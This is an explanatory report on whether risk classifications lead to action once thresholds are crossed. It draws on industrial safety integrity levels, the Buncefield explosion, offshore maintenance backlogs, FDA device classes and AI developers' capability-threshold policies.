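# Do risk classifications change what organizations do once thresholds are crossed?

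## What does a risk tier require, and where can the link to action break?

Organizations that handle dangerous things usually sort them into risk tiers before deciding how to treat them. Each tier carries duties, so a medical device, laboratory or development loan in a high tier needs more testing, approval or supervision than one in a low tier. A threshold is the measured value or judged condition that separates two tiers. Regulators, standards bodies and lenders have used such schemes for decades, and AI companies have built safety policies on the same pattern since 2023. These schemes protect people only if organizations carry out the duties.

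Risk schemes classify different things. In industrial plants, they classify safety functions, such as a valve that must open within two seconds when vessel pressure reaches 2.6 bar. An overview of functional safety by the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2022), describes four safety integrity levels, from level 1, which cuts a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, to level 4, which cuts it by 10,000 to 100,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, general controls such as registration and adverse-event reports apply to class I, class II adds special controls such as performance standards, and class III needs the agency's approval before sale. Biosafety levels apply to laboratory work with microbes and toxins. According to ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a US government page, the level determines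 the building, protective equipment, access rules and working practices, and each level builds on the one below. Development banks classify the projects they finance, and the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026) rates them High, Substantial, Moderate or Low. For AI models, the dividing line is a capability threshold, which METR (2025), a research organization that compared twelve companies' policies, defines as the point where a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions.

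Risk classifications also differ in legal force. Federal law governs a device's class. The main American biosafety manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, according to its foreword, although its editors recognize that some people use it as a regulation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework of the large AI developer Anthropic, is voluntary.

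### Assigned tiers and triggers

Organizations set some risk tiers before work starts. Engineers derive a safety integrity level from a risk assessment when they design a plant, and a laboratory sets a project's biosafety level before experiments begin. The duties then apply from the first day, and the organization can include their cost in the original budget.

A trigger comes later, when someone finds during operation that a threshold has been crossed, and it brings a new duty into force. For a trigger to work, someone has to keep measuring, and someone has to interrupt work that already has deadlines and customers. Capability thresholds mostly operate this way, because a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model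 exceeded a certain capability level. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Such a trigger can arise in the middle of a project. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

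The World Bank combines the two arrangements. Management confirms a project's class when it decides to proceed with preparation, but staff review the class throughout the project and revise it when, for example, unforeseen risks appear. Moving a project from Moderate to High halfway through construction is a trigger, and it brings the difficulty of changing work already under way.

With an assigned tier, people may be tempted to get around the rules by under-classification, which means placing something lower than the rule's own criteria would. With a trigger, they can also use trigger avoidance, which means arranging size, timing, measurement or definitions so that nobody records the threshold as crossed.

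### Six steps from tier to action

Someone must measure the hazard, classify the result, decide on a response, act, keep up the action and check that all this happened. The link from tier to action can break at any of these six steps.

In an invented example, a water company owns an old earth dam that leaks a little. Under the company's safety plan, the dam is in the normal tier while seepage stays below 20 litres a minute. Above that, the dam enters an elevated tier, and the company must lower the reservoir by two metres within a week, inspect the dam daily, and keep the water down until engineers have made repairs. An outside engineer reviews the arrangements once a year. This autumn the true seepage is 25 litres a minute.

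1. Measure. Silt has half blocked the gauge, which reads 14 litres. The technician writes down 14 every week and no trigger occurs.
2. Classify. Suppose instead that the gauge is clean and reads 25. The technician puts the excess down to a wet month and leaves the dam in the normal tier, though the plan makes no allowance for rain.
3. Decide. Suppose the technician does report an elevated dam. Only the operations director can order the water released, and the director waits for another reading, then for the end of the irrigation season.
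4. Act. Suppose the director gives the order the same day. The outlet valve has seized, and after a week the reservoir has dropped by half a metre.
5. Keep up the action. Suppose the valve works and the water falls by two metres. Six weeks later the farmers downstream are complaining, and the company lets the reservoir refill before the repair has begun. The daily inspections have become weekly ones.
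6. Check. The outside engineer confirms that the director signed the order on time and never asks for the water levels, so the refilling goes unreported.

Small losses add up along such a chain. If each of the first five steps holds 90 percent of the time when the steps before it have held, the reservoir reaches and stays at the level the plan requires in only 59 percent of cases (0.9 to the fifth power). An auditor who looks at only one step would report 90 percent. Some breaks are also harder to see than others. A director who delays leaves a dated report on file, but a blocked gauge produces the same record as a sound dam. A long run without triggers is therefore ambiguous until someone has tested the gauge.

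Measurement can also fail because no test yet exists that can settle the classification. Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The company says it applied the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. This preserved the link between classification and action, but it meant acting before the classification was settled, and another company facing the same ambiguity could as easily have waited.

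It also matters who is responsible for each step. The FDA classifies a device, and the manufacturer carries out the duties. The World Bank classifies a project and monitors it, while the borrower does the work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary AI commitments, the laboratories define safety, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. That leaves no second party to catch an error from one step at the next, though it doesn't mean that such errors occur.

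### Why rules and daily work come apart

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation for broken steps that doesn't depend on anyone cutting corners or acting in bad faith. Organizations need money, permission and trust from outsiders, who judge them partly by whether they have the departments, procedures and certified professionals expected of a proper organization. Adopting these things therefore helps an organization survive, whether or not they improve the work.

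Organizations have trouble following the rules they adopt because general rules fit particular cases badly, following them costs money, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Strict enforcement would mostly produce a public record of the organization's own inefficiency. If it refused the rules or openly admitted that they do not work, it would lose legitimacy. So it keeps the formal structure but does not make daily work conform to it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and stop collecting data on results. In their example, a hospital's goal becomes treating patients rather than curing them. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and people rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith". Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also often take credentials at face value.

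Meyer and Rowan expect the tightest link between rule and work where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers and governments can find fault with a car more easily than with a high school graduate. Most high-tier duties guard against rare events, so a plant that skips its tests will usually get through the year without an incident, as will a plant that does them. Risk tiers would then resemble schools more than car factories, and one would expect the widest gaps between rule and work where nobody examines the action itself. This is only an expectation, because the 1977 article is a theoretical argument with illustrations. It does not count how often decoupling happens, and it ends by proposing studies.

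An organization can also follow a rule without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. The water company that refills its reservoir early has a policy–practice gap. If it holds the water two metres down for a year and the dam fails anyway because the leak was three metres down, it has a means–ends gap. They argue that the means–ends gap has become the more common and consequential of the two, as growing demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies say. The consequences they list include increasingly complicated internal structures, perpetual reform and resources diverted from the core goal. The six steps test only for the policy–practice gap, so an organization can pass all of them with a precaution that was wrong from the start.

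Whether an organization has adopted a plan is a poor guide to whether it uses the plan. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco about strategic planning. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, and the documents they called strategic plans varied widely. Some directors had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice.

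*Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), a study of 17 multinational corporations based on 359 interviews, found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Responses that arose locally, without coordination across the firm, could be intentional or unplanned. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, draws on earlier research to explain that unplanned decoupling arises when employees have unclear mandates and are judged by metrics that leave out ethics. A fine might stop deliberate evasion but would do little where staff have no time to do what the policy requires.

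### The case for tiers

Defenders of tiers argue that there are never enough inspectors, engineers or hours to treat every hazard as the worst one, and that ranking hazards at least sends people to the right places. Under the World Bank directive, the Bank allocates responsibilities, resources and support based on a project's class. Practice managers outside the project team must clear the environmental and social documents at appraisal for High and Substantial projects, while the team's own specialist can clear them for Moderate and Low projects.

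A tier can also give people inside an organization a requirement to insist on. Anthropic calls its policy an "internal forcing function" and credits it with the development of classifiers that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers are part of a set of safeguards that the company activated in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and nobody knows what it would have built without one. Still, it names a particular measure and a date, which is more specific than a general assurance of good intentions.

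Meyer and Rowan do not really support the other side either. They take no position on whether loosely coupled organizations serve society badly, and they suggest that public commitments, even ceremonial ones, may oblige the people who make them to do their best.

The dispute depends on whether projects are sorted accurately and whether the extra attention changes the precautions or only the paperwork. Accuracy matters more as attention becomes more concentrated. For example, a dangerous project that the World Bank wrongly rates Moderate doesn't get the outside clearance that a higher rating would require.

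### What each kind of evidence can show

Audits and inspections come closest to showing whether organizations do what a tier requires, because they record how many sites were checked as well as how many failed. If inspectors visit 100 sites and find the required test overdue at 30, the overdue rate is 30%, and if they chose the sites at random, they can use that rate to estimate how many other sites are overdue. However, Bromley and colleagues cite Michael Power's work on auditing, which describes organizations setting up committees and officers to manage the external audit. The audit takes place, but it stays inside those units and is only loosely tied to the organization's main work, so a high pass rate may reflect the quality of the files rather than what the organization does.

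Published policies are less direct evidence of what companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies set out their precautions, and some of the highest scores on particular criteria went to companies outside the leading five. One possible explanation it offers is that companies can publish ambitious commitments more easily when they are under less pressure to implement them. It also notes that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance than its documents suggest.

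Accident reports can show where and how a chain broke in more detail than any audit, but they cover only failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. According to the IEC overview, 44 percent, or about 15 incidents, stemmed from a faulty specification, 20 percent from changes made after the system entered service, and 15 percent from operation and maintenance. Because the study doesn't show how many plants had equally poor specifications and no accident, the 44 percent doesn't measure how often specifications are bad. The findings are also old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis of its 1995 edition unchanged, on the view that the lessons still held.

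Comparisons between tiers are easy to misread. Suppose class III devices injure more patients than class I devices. Class III includes devices that sustain life, and federal law automatically places new types of device there, so the difference in injuries would reflect both the tier's requirements and the risks of the devices in it. Staff who supervise high-risk projects more closely will also find more problems in them, even if the projects are no worse.

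A fairer comparison is between very similar cases on opposite sides of a threshold, or between the same case before and after it changes tier. The first is unreliable if people can manipulate a measurement to fall just under the threshold, because the cases on either side are then no longer alike. The second is hard to interpret because cases often change tier just after something has gone wrong, and the organization may be responding to that event rather than to the new tier.

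## Do industrial safety systems get the testing their safety integrity level demands?

Industrial plants are the easiest place to start because their tiers correspond to probabilities that an operator can estimate and check. The tiers apply to safety instrumented functions, which automatically bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. On a fuel tank, for example, a sensor near the roof detects a high level, a logic unit compares the signal with a limit, and a valve on the inlet pipe closes. The function fails if any of these three parts fails. Because the function may sit idle for years, a seized valve can go unnoticed until the tank overfills.

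### How the test interval sets the level

Engineers rate such a function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Much of that chance comes from hidden faults, which only a test or a real emergency reveals. For a single device, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *A new approach for follow-up of safety instrumented systems (SIS)*, give this approximation:

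probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate includes only dangerous faults that stay undetected between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any time between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval before someone finds it.

Suppose a device has 2 such failures per million hours. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.0088 if it is tested every year (8,760 hours) and 0.026 if it is tested every three years. The four safety integrity levels (SILs) are bands of this probability. The last column of the table gives the longest test interval that would keep the example device within each band.

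| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Longest test interval for the example device |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 14 months |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 6 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 4 days |

The device therefore meets SIL 2 if it is tested every year, but only SIL 1 if it is tested every three years. With the longer interval, it is three times as likely to fail when needed, even though the device is unchanged and its rating in the design documents is still SIL 2.

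Shared failures limit how much a second device helps. Suppose two of these devices are installed so that either can stop the flow, and a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as the same wrong setting, that disables both. Hauge and Lundteigen's formula for such a pair gives a failure probability of about 0.00096 with yearly tests, just inside SIL 3. Shared causes account for roughly nine-tenths of that figure. With tests every three years, the probability rises to 0.0034, so the pair also drops a tier, to SIL 2.

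The arithmetic assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and leaves the equipment as good as new. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) explain in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* why operators can't fully meet either condition. Testing with a real gas leak or fire would create a new hazard, so technicians only simulate the emergency, and they can introduce new faults by calibrating or reconnecting something wrongly. They also often test one part at a time. If a valve accounted for three-quarters of the example device's failures, and technicians tested it every three years and everything else yearly, the result would be 0.022, which would put the function at SIL 1 even though the records would show a test every year.

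### What the standards ask of operators

The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as oil and chemicals. At the design stage, engineers assign a safety function its safety integrity level (SIL). They then write down what the function must do and use assumed failure rates to choose a test interval that meets the level.

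Once the plant is running, the operator has to test the safety functions, record failures, and use the records to confirm that each function still achieves its SIL. The operator must also check other design assumptions, such as how often each function is needed. If the hardware or software needs to change, the work goes back to the relevant design phase.

Hauge and Lundteigen's guidelines compare the number of failures found in testing with the number expected from the assumed failure rate. At a plant with 500 smoke detectors, each with an assumed rate of 1 hidden dangerous failure per million hours, technicians should find about four failed detectors a year. If they find more, the assumed rate was probably too low, and the operator should look for the cause and consider testing more often. Finding fewer can justify testing less often. In one worked case, a plant with 800 detectors had 11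 expected failures over two years but technicians found only 2, so it was reasonable to consider doubling the test interval. A longer interval is therefore not a breach in itself, provided the operator has failure data to support it.

Such data have to come from the plant itself. *Operational data-driven prediction for failure rates of equipment in safety instrumented systems* (2019) reviewed reported failures at six Norwegian oil and gas facilities, offshore and onshore, and found that similar equipment failed at different rates and in different ways from one facility to the next. A single handbook rate used at the design stage can't have been right for all six. At a facility with a higher failure rate than the designers assumed, a safety function could miss its SIL even if technicians did every test on time.

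Operators were poorly equipped to notice this. In a survey that Hauge and Lundteigen presented in 2008, the quality of failure data varied because companies lacked adequate procedures for reporting and collecting it. Companies also set performance targets for groups of components rather than for whole functions. This is a serious problem because a SIL applies to a function, so a company that tracks all its valves as one group may not know which functions have fallen below their level. Companies also did not always classify failures as the standards do, and they had no consistent procedures for updating failure rates or adjusting test intervals. The presentation gives no counts, so it is unclear how common these problems were.

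### Buncefield

Technicians at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London periodically tested a protective switch that could not work, according to *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's joint regulator of major accident hazards. Tank 912 had two defences against overfilling. A gauge showed the level in the control room and set off alarms, and an independent high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves if the gauge failed.

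The switch, which dated from July 2004, had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after each test. The supplier did not explain this to the company that installed and maintained the switch. Its staff apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After each periodic test the lever stayed unsecured, either already in the inoperable position or free to fall into it. Testing could therefore disable the switch, although in the formula a test restores the device.

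The gauge was unreliable too, sticking 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not enter the failures in the defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

At 3.05 a.m. on 11 December the reading stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. The gauge's alarms depended on the same reading, so they did not sound, and the switch did not trigger either. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6.01. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

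Staff had kept tanks in use without working switches before. By early April 2004 they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet they kept using the tank until the replacement arrived in July. Another busy petrol tank had run without a switch for at least nine months. This happened even though the depot was in the top tier of Britain's major-hazard regulations and independent auditors had examined its management systems.

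### How companies chose the levels

After the explosion, the official investigation board recommended that fuel companies systematically determine the SIL their overfill protection needed. Companies mostly used layer of protection analysis, which Chambers (2020) describes in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. An analyst estimates how often something could start an overfill, such as a stuck gauge or a valve opened to the wrong tank. The analyst multiplies this by the probability that each existing safeguard fails, and by other factors such as the chance that the vapour ignites. If the resulting frequency is above a target, dividing the target by the frequency gives the highest probability of failure on demand that a new safety function can have. For example, a frequency of 1 in 20,000 years and a target of 1 in a million years give a probability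 of 0.02, which is SIL 1.

Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected data from 15 of these studies and examined seven in detail. The assumed chance of ignition ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. The total frequency of events that could start an overfill ranged from about once in 4,000 years to about 12 times a year. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between the sites and in what the analysts counted, but the reviewers found inappropriate or highly uncertain data in most of the studies. Many used a tank gauge failure rate of about once in ten years without supporting evidence, whereas the gauge at Buncefield had been sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year.

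Several errors recurred:

- Analysts copied values from the standard's example tables without showing that they suited the site.
- They treated safeguards as independent when both relied on the same level sensor, and some counted low staffing two or three times as a reason why nobody would be hurt.
- Several claimed better reliability for ordinary control equipment than the standard allows.
- None of the 15 explained how they had identified all the events that could start an overfill, and only one tested how far its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

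Chambers later pointed out another error, in which analysts consider only one cause of an accident, or only the worst one. Suppose four causes each lead to a fatal overfill once in 20,000 years. Each alone requires SIL 1, as in the example above. Together they cause an accident every 5,000 years, which requires a failure probability of 0.005, or SIL 2. An analyst who looks at one cause at a time therefore unintentionally places the function one level too low.

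The levels that the 15 studies recommended varied much less than their assumptions. Eleven recommended SIL 2, one recommended SIL 1, and three recommended no SIL-rated system. But when the reviewers used each study's own figures to calculate the required probability of failure on demand, the results ranged from 0.6, which is too high for any SIL, to 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Based on those results, a less reliable system would have been enough in eight of the eleven studies that recommended SIL 2, and a more reliable one was needed in another.

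Chambers and colleagues thought that recommending high-integrity systems was a good position, given the problems in the analyses. The consultants seem to have made up for weak numbers with cautious judgement. This probably protected people better than following the calculations would have, but it also means the integrity level was not really derived from the hazard. The reviewers took the companies' information at face value and did not examine whether the companies installed what the studies recommended.

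### Testing and maintenance offshore

From 2004 to 2007, Britain's HSE inspected maintenance at nearly 100 offshore oil and gas installations run by 33 companies, in a programme called Key Programme 3. The inspections covered safety-critical elements, meaning equipment whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident. These include safety instrumented functions, but also equipment without a SIL, such as fire doors.

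According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors, two of them specialists, gave each topic a traffic-light score. Red meant non-compliance or a major failing, amber meant an isolated failure or incomplete system, green meant compliance, and white meant no test or no evidence. A central committee then decided the overall score for each topic on each platform. Inspectors also scored tests of individual items such as emergency shutdown valves and ventilation dampers.

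HSE's offshore head reported in a trade magazine that companies tested too few functions from end to end, which reduced the functions' reliability (Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*). Performance standards were often too general to measure, and many had no pass mark, such as a maximum closing time for a valve, so onshore managers couldn't tell whether equipment met its standard even where technicians had maintained it. The ten mobile drilling units in the programme did better than other installations on most topics but no better on the maintenance of safety-critical elements. The units' water deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the refuges where crews shelter caused particular concern. Powell gives no percentages for the test results, so the article does not show how often equipment failed.

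Results often differed widely between installations owned by the same company, and between management systems unrelated to an installation's age, so it is hard to blame the problems on old equipment alone. Powell thought that better planning and training and clearer test standards could significantly improve results without major capital spending.

Maslin's *Tackling the backlog* reports industry figures showing that outstanding safety-critical maintenance on the average British installation grew from about 1,950 hours in 2009 to about 8,900 in 2014. The largest part of the 2014 total, nearly 4,000 hours, was work that companies had formally postponed. Some in the industry argued that companies were finding and listing more problems, partly because of HSE's inspections, and that some over-reported to avoid trouble with the regulator. This may explain part of the rise. Fewer companies were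 reporting by 2014, and the quality of their data was uncertain, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

More recent British evidence is mixed:

- Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers, gives HSE's scores for how companies managed safety-critical elements. Ten of 26 inspections in 2019 ended in a rating of poor or very poor, as did 4 of 22 in 2020 and 3 of 19 in the first part of 2021.
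- In 2023, The Press and Journal reported on 28 HSE letters about 15 installations. The Magnus platform had 17,800 hours of overdue safety-critical work, and Montrose had 12,852 hours of safety-critical deferrals.
- A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2025) lists the operators that received formal improvement notices over maintenance backlogs. There were six in 2022/23, three in 2023/24 and two in 2024/25.
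- For 2024, The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices* reports that 30 percent of 477 HSE inspection scores, on all subjects, were poor or worse.

The trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK) says backlogs are falling. Its *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports a decline during 2024, and Wilson's (2025) minutes of a meeting between industry and the regulator record another over the summer of 2025. In the same minutes, HSE says it ranks the worst companies and installations in a red category. The minutes also record that, even as backlogs fell, HSE had become concerned about the performance of fire protection systems, had taken enforcement action, and planned to inspect selected installations in 2026.

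By contrast, the newest figures from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, show that the preventive maintenance backlog on permanently installed facilities nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, although companies spent more hours on maintenance in both years than in earlier years. Several facilities did not keep to their own schedules for preventive maintenance critical to health, safety and the environment. Results for safety barriers still varied significantly between facilities, but several barriers that used to fall short of the industry's requirements were improving. Havtil thinks this may be due to greater awareness and better testing.

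These figures show that companies often do the required work late, but not what share of functions have dropped below their SIL, because hours of overdue work don't measure reliability.

### Does a backlog mean lost protection?

In its defence, the industry argues that late maintenance does not by itself make equipment fail, and that specialists have reviewed the overdue work and judged the risk. In 2023 OEUK's safety director told The Press and Journal that 40 percent of the overdue work had moved into the deferred category after such a review.

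The formula partly supports the second point. The example device can go 10,000 hours between tests and stay in SIL 2, so a yearly test can be about seven weeks late. A device that fails half as often could be tested every two years and stay in SIL 2. But the operator has to know the margin for each function, which is hard for companies that set targets only for groups of components, as some did in Hauge and Lundteigen's survey.

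The argument also applies only to overdue tests. When a test or inspection has found a dangerous fault, the device gives no protection until someone repairs it. The total counts two hours of overdue work on a failed shutdown valve the same as two hours of routine greasing. Powell, though critical of the industry, also thought backlogs and deferrals gave managers only a limited picture of the condition of safety-critical equipment.

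The claim that specialists have assessed the risk is easier to check, and HSE found that it was not always true. Energy Voice, a trade news site, reports that Apache had 25,800 hours of overdue safety-critical work on seven installations, and that nobody had assessed the risk for more than 6,000 of those hours. After a deluge system on TotalEnergies' Dunbar platform failed its test, staff returned it to service without retesting the water flow. For eight months they repeatedly confirmed that debris was blocking the nozzles, but did not assess the risk or order a repair.

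Even if every overdue job is assessed, assessing each one separately can miss their combined risk. In 2014 HSE served a notice on BP over the backlog on its Bruce platform. HSE's head said the operator had given no thought to the combined effect of so much overdue work. A late gas detector test may be tolerable if the shutdown valves are in good order, and a late valve test may be tolerable if the detector is, but neither judgement holds if both tests are late. These are a few cases that reached the press, so they can't show how common such gaps are.

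Accident records give the industry some support. British hydrocarbon releases roughly halved while the backlog grew, according to Maslin, and OEUK reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major release. Havtil's overall indicator of major-accident risk has also improved over the long term. But a year without a release is weak evidence that equipment needed only after one would work. In 2017, a corroded pipe on Shell's Brent Charlie platform released 200 kilograms of gas, which did not ignite, and 1,550 kilograms of crude oil. According to HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release* (2025), ventilation fans that should have limited the effects did not work properly because the company had not suitably maintained them either.

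Havtil, the regulator, tested the link between backlog and accidents more directly in a 2024 study that compared the amount of outstanding repair work with the number of reported incidents. Skogen's *Hva sier RNNP-dataene om vedlikehold* presents the results. The two moved together over time on permanent offshore installations, and at onshore plants more outstanding repair work went with more incidents. Workers' views of maintenance also varied with the amount of outstanding repair work. This doesn't prove that late repairs caused the incidents, since an ageing or badly run plant could produce more of both. But the findings make it hard to treat a large repair backlog as harmless, and they put the burden on operators to show that each safety function still works.

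## Does a medical device's class decide how it is tested and followed up?

Offshore operators schedule their own safety tests, and an inspector may look at the results years later. Risk tiers should have a better chance of working for medical devices, because a manufacturer can't legally sell a high-risk product until the FDA approves it. If legal force is enough to make a tier's duties apply in practice, they should apply here.

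### Three classes and two routes to market

The FDA classifies types of device rather than individual products. Tongue depressors and reading glasses are in class I, powered bone drills in class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in class III. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009), an audit by the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, a class III device must sustain life, be important for preventing serious harm to health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk. There must also be too little information to tell whether the controls for the lower classes would make it safe and effective. A device type can therefore move down a class as evidence builds up.

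Most devices need no review before sale. Manufacturers listed about 50,000 devices with the FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, and 67 percent were exempt, nearly all of those in class I. Another 31 percent went through a review called 510(k) clearance, and 1 percent went through a stricter one, premarket approval.

A manufacturer seeking premarket approval must provide evidence that its device is safe and effective, while one seeking 510(k) clearance must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For 510(k) clearance, an FDA reviewer rejects the new device if its intended use is different, or if it uses different technology that raises new types of questions about safety or effectiveness. Otherwise, the manufacturer's description or test data must show that the two devices are equivalent.

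| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | Usually not required | Usually required |
| Factory inspection as part of the review | Generally no | Yes |
| FDA's average cost per review, 2005 | $18,200 | $870,000 |
| Standard fee for the manufacturer, 2009 | $3,693 | $200,725 |

The older device may itself have reached the market through 510(k). GAO points out that the FDA could be comparing a device submitted in 2008 with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. Even if each version closely resembles the one before it, the twentieth may have little in common with the first.

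### Class III devices that skipped premarket approval

When Congress created the three classes in 1976, it intended every class III device to go through premarket approval eventually. It made an exception for device types already on sale and for later products substantially equivalent to them. Manufacturers could bring these to market through 510(k) until the FDA either required premarket approval for that type by regulation or moved it to a lower class.

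By the late 1980s, the FDA had not acted on many of these types. In 1990 Congress ordered it to decide by December 1995 which ones would stay in class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring approval. In 1994 the FDA drew up a strategy for 117 device types. It gave priority to 15 that it considered an unreasonably high risk to public health, but set no dates for finishing the work. By October 2008 it had moved 45 of the 117 types to a lower class and required approval for 53. Manufacturers could still use 510(k) for the other 19, including 4 of the 15 priority types.

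GAO found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed 342 class III submissions under 510(k) and cleared 228 of them, covering 24 device types. In the same five years it granted 170 original premarket approvals. The comparison is rough, since the FDA also approved 664 supplements for significant changes to devices it had approved earlier, but 510(k) was clearly more than a minor exception for class III. In the FDA's databases, 66 percent of the 228 cleared submissions were flagged as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with 25 percent of the cleared class II submissions.

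The class made some difference even on the easier route. The FDA found 29 percent of the class III submissions not equivalent, against 3 percent of those in classes I and II. Either reviewers were stricter with class III or manufacturers were trying to use 510(k) for devices that didn't fit it. Manufacturers' associations told GAO that the process was rigorous and let the FDA ask for whatever information it needed. But even when applied perfectly, the equivalence test shows only that a device is like an older one, which may never have gone through a clinical trial.

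Not all 228 clearances reduced patients' protection. The FDA eventually decided that many of the old class III types, including most dental implants, belonged in class II, where 510(k) is the normal route. For those types, the long wait probably did patients little harm. But nobody could tell which types these were until the FDA had reviewed them, and its officials told GAO they would do the reviews as resources and priorities permitted.

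The FDA began working through the last 26 types in 2009. It aimed to finish by mid-2015 but did not finish until December 2019, according to GAO's follow-up to the audit. That was 43 years after the original law and 24 years after the deadline Congress had set. These devices had been in the highest tier all along, but that tier's most important requirement did not apply to them until the FDA made a decision.

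### Metal-on-metal hips

Two of the FDA's 15 priority types were artificial hips in which a metal ball, attached to a stem in the thighbone, turns inside a metal cup in the pelvis. GAO found that the FDA cleared 20 submissions for these hips in the five years it studied. In 2002 the FDA turned down a petition to move them to a lower class, and in 2005 it received another. While the FDA considered the second petition, manufacturers could keep using 510(k), the easier route.

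One of the hips was the ASR, made by DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, traced the ASR's clearance back through a chain of 95 earlier devices. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the article concludes that nobody had ever shown the ASR to be safe and effective. Australia's joint registry compared it with conventional hips. After nine months it was clear that more ASR patients needed repeat surgery, and the difference then grew much larger.

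According to the article, a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before sale. A trial could also have missed it, because trials usually follow far fewer patients than a national registry does. But the registry could detect the problem only after surgeons had implanted the device, and removing it takes another operation. DePuy began recalling the ASR cup in March 2010, according to FDA's entry for one size, *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 62 mm* (2010). The entry lists three 510(k) numbers for the product.

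In January 2013, the FDA proposed requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and it issued the final order in February 2016. From May 2016, manufacturers had to stop marketing the hips until they had an approved application, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The trade publisher ORTHOWORLD reported that five manufacturers still had clearance to sell them that year. The requirement was very strict once it took effect, but that was six years after the ASR recall.

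### Studies after approval

The FDA sometimes grants premarket approval to a device whose long-term effects are still uncertain, on the condition that the manufacturer studies it further. For example, it may require the manufacturer to follow the patients in the original trial for several more years. The manufacturer can sell the device in the meantime.

*Condition of Approval Studies as a Postmarket Tool* (Brown, Bezabeh and Duggirala, 2005), written by FDA staff, covers all 127 original applications that the agency approved from 1998 to 2000. The FDA required a clinical study after approval for 45 of them, so even in class III, about two-thirds of approvals carried no such requirement.

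Brown and colleagues first asked FDA staff to find the manufacturers' reports, and staff found files for 19 of the 45 studies. The team then surveyed each device's lead reviewer, the FDA employee responsible for its application. About 40 percent of the original reviewers had left the agency or moved to another unit, but the team received answers on 39 devices. Reviewers said that final results were due for 11 studies and that the FDA had received complete results for 5. Two studies still had not started two or more years after approval. Neither the files nor the survey produced any information on eight studies.

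These results reflect worse on the FDA's record-keeping than on the manufacturers. Reviewers believed that 30 of the 45 studies had started, and most were not yet due. A missing file may mean that the manufacturer did nothing or that it sent a report nobody could find.

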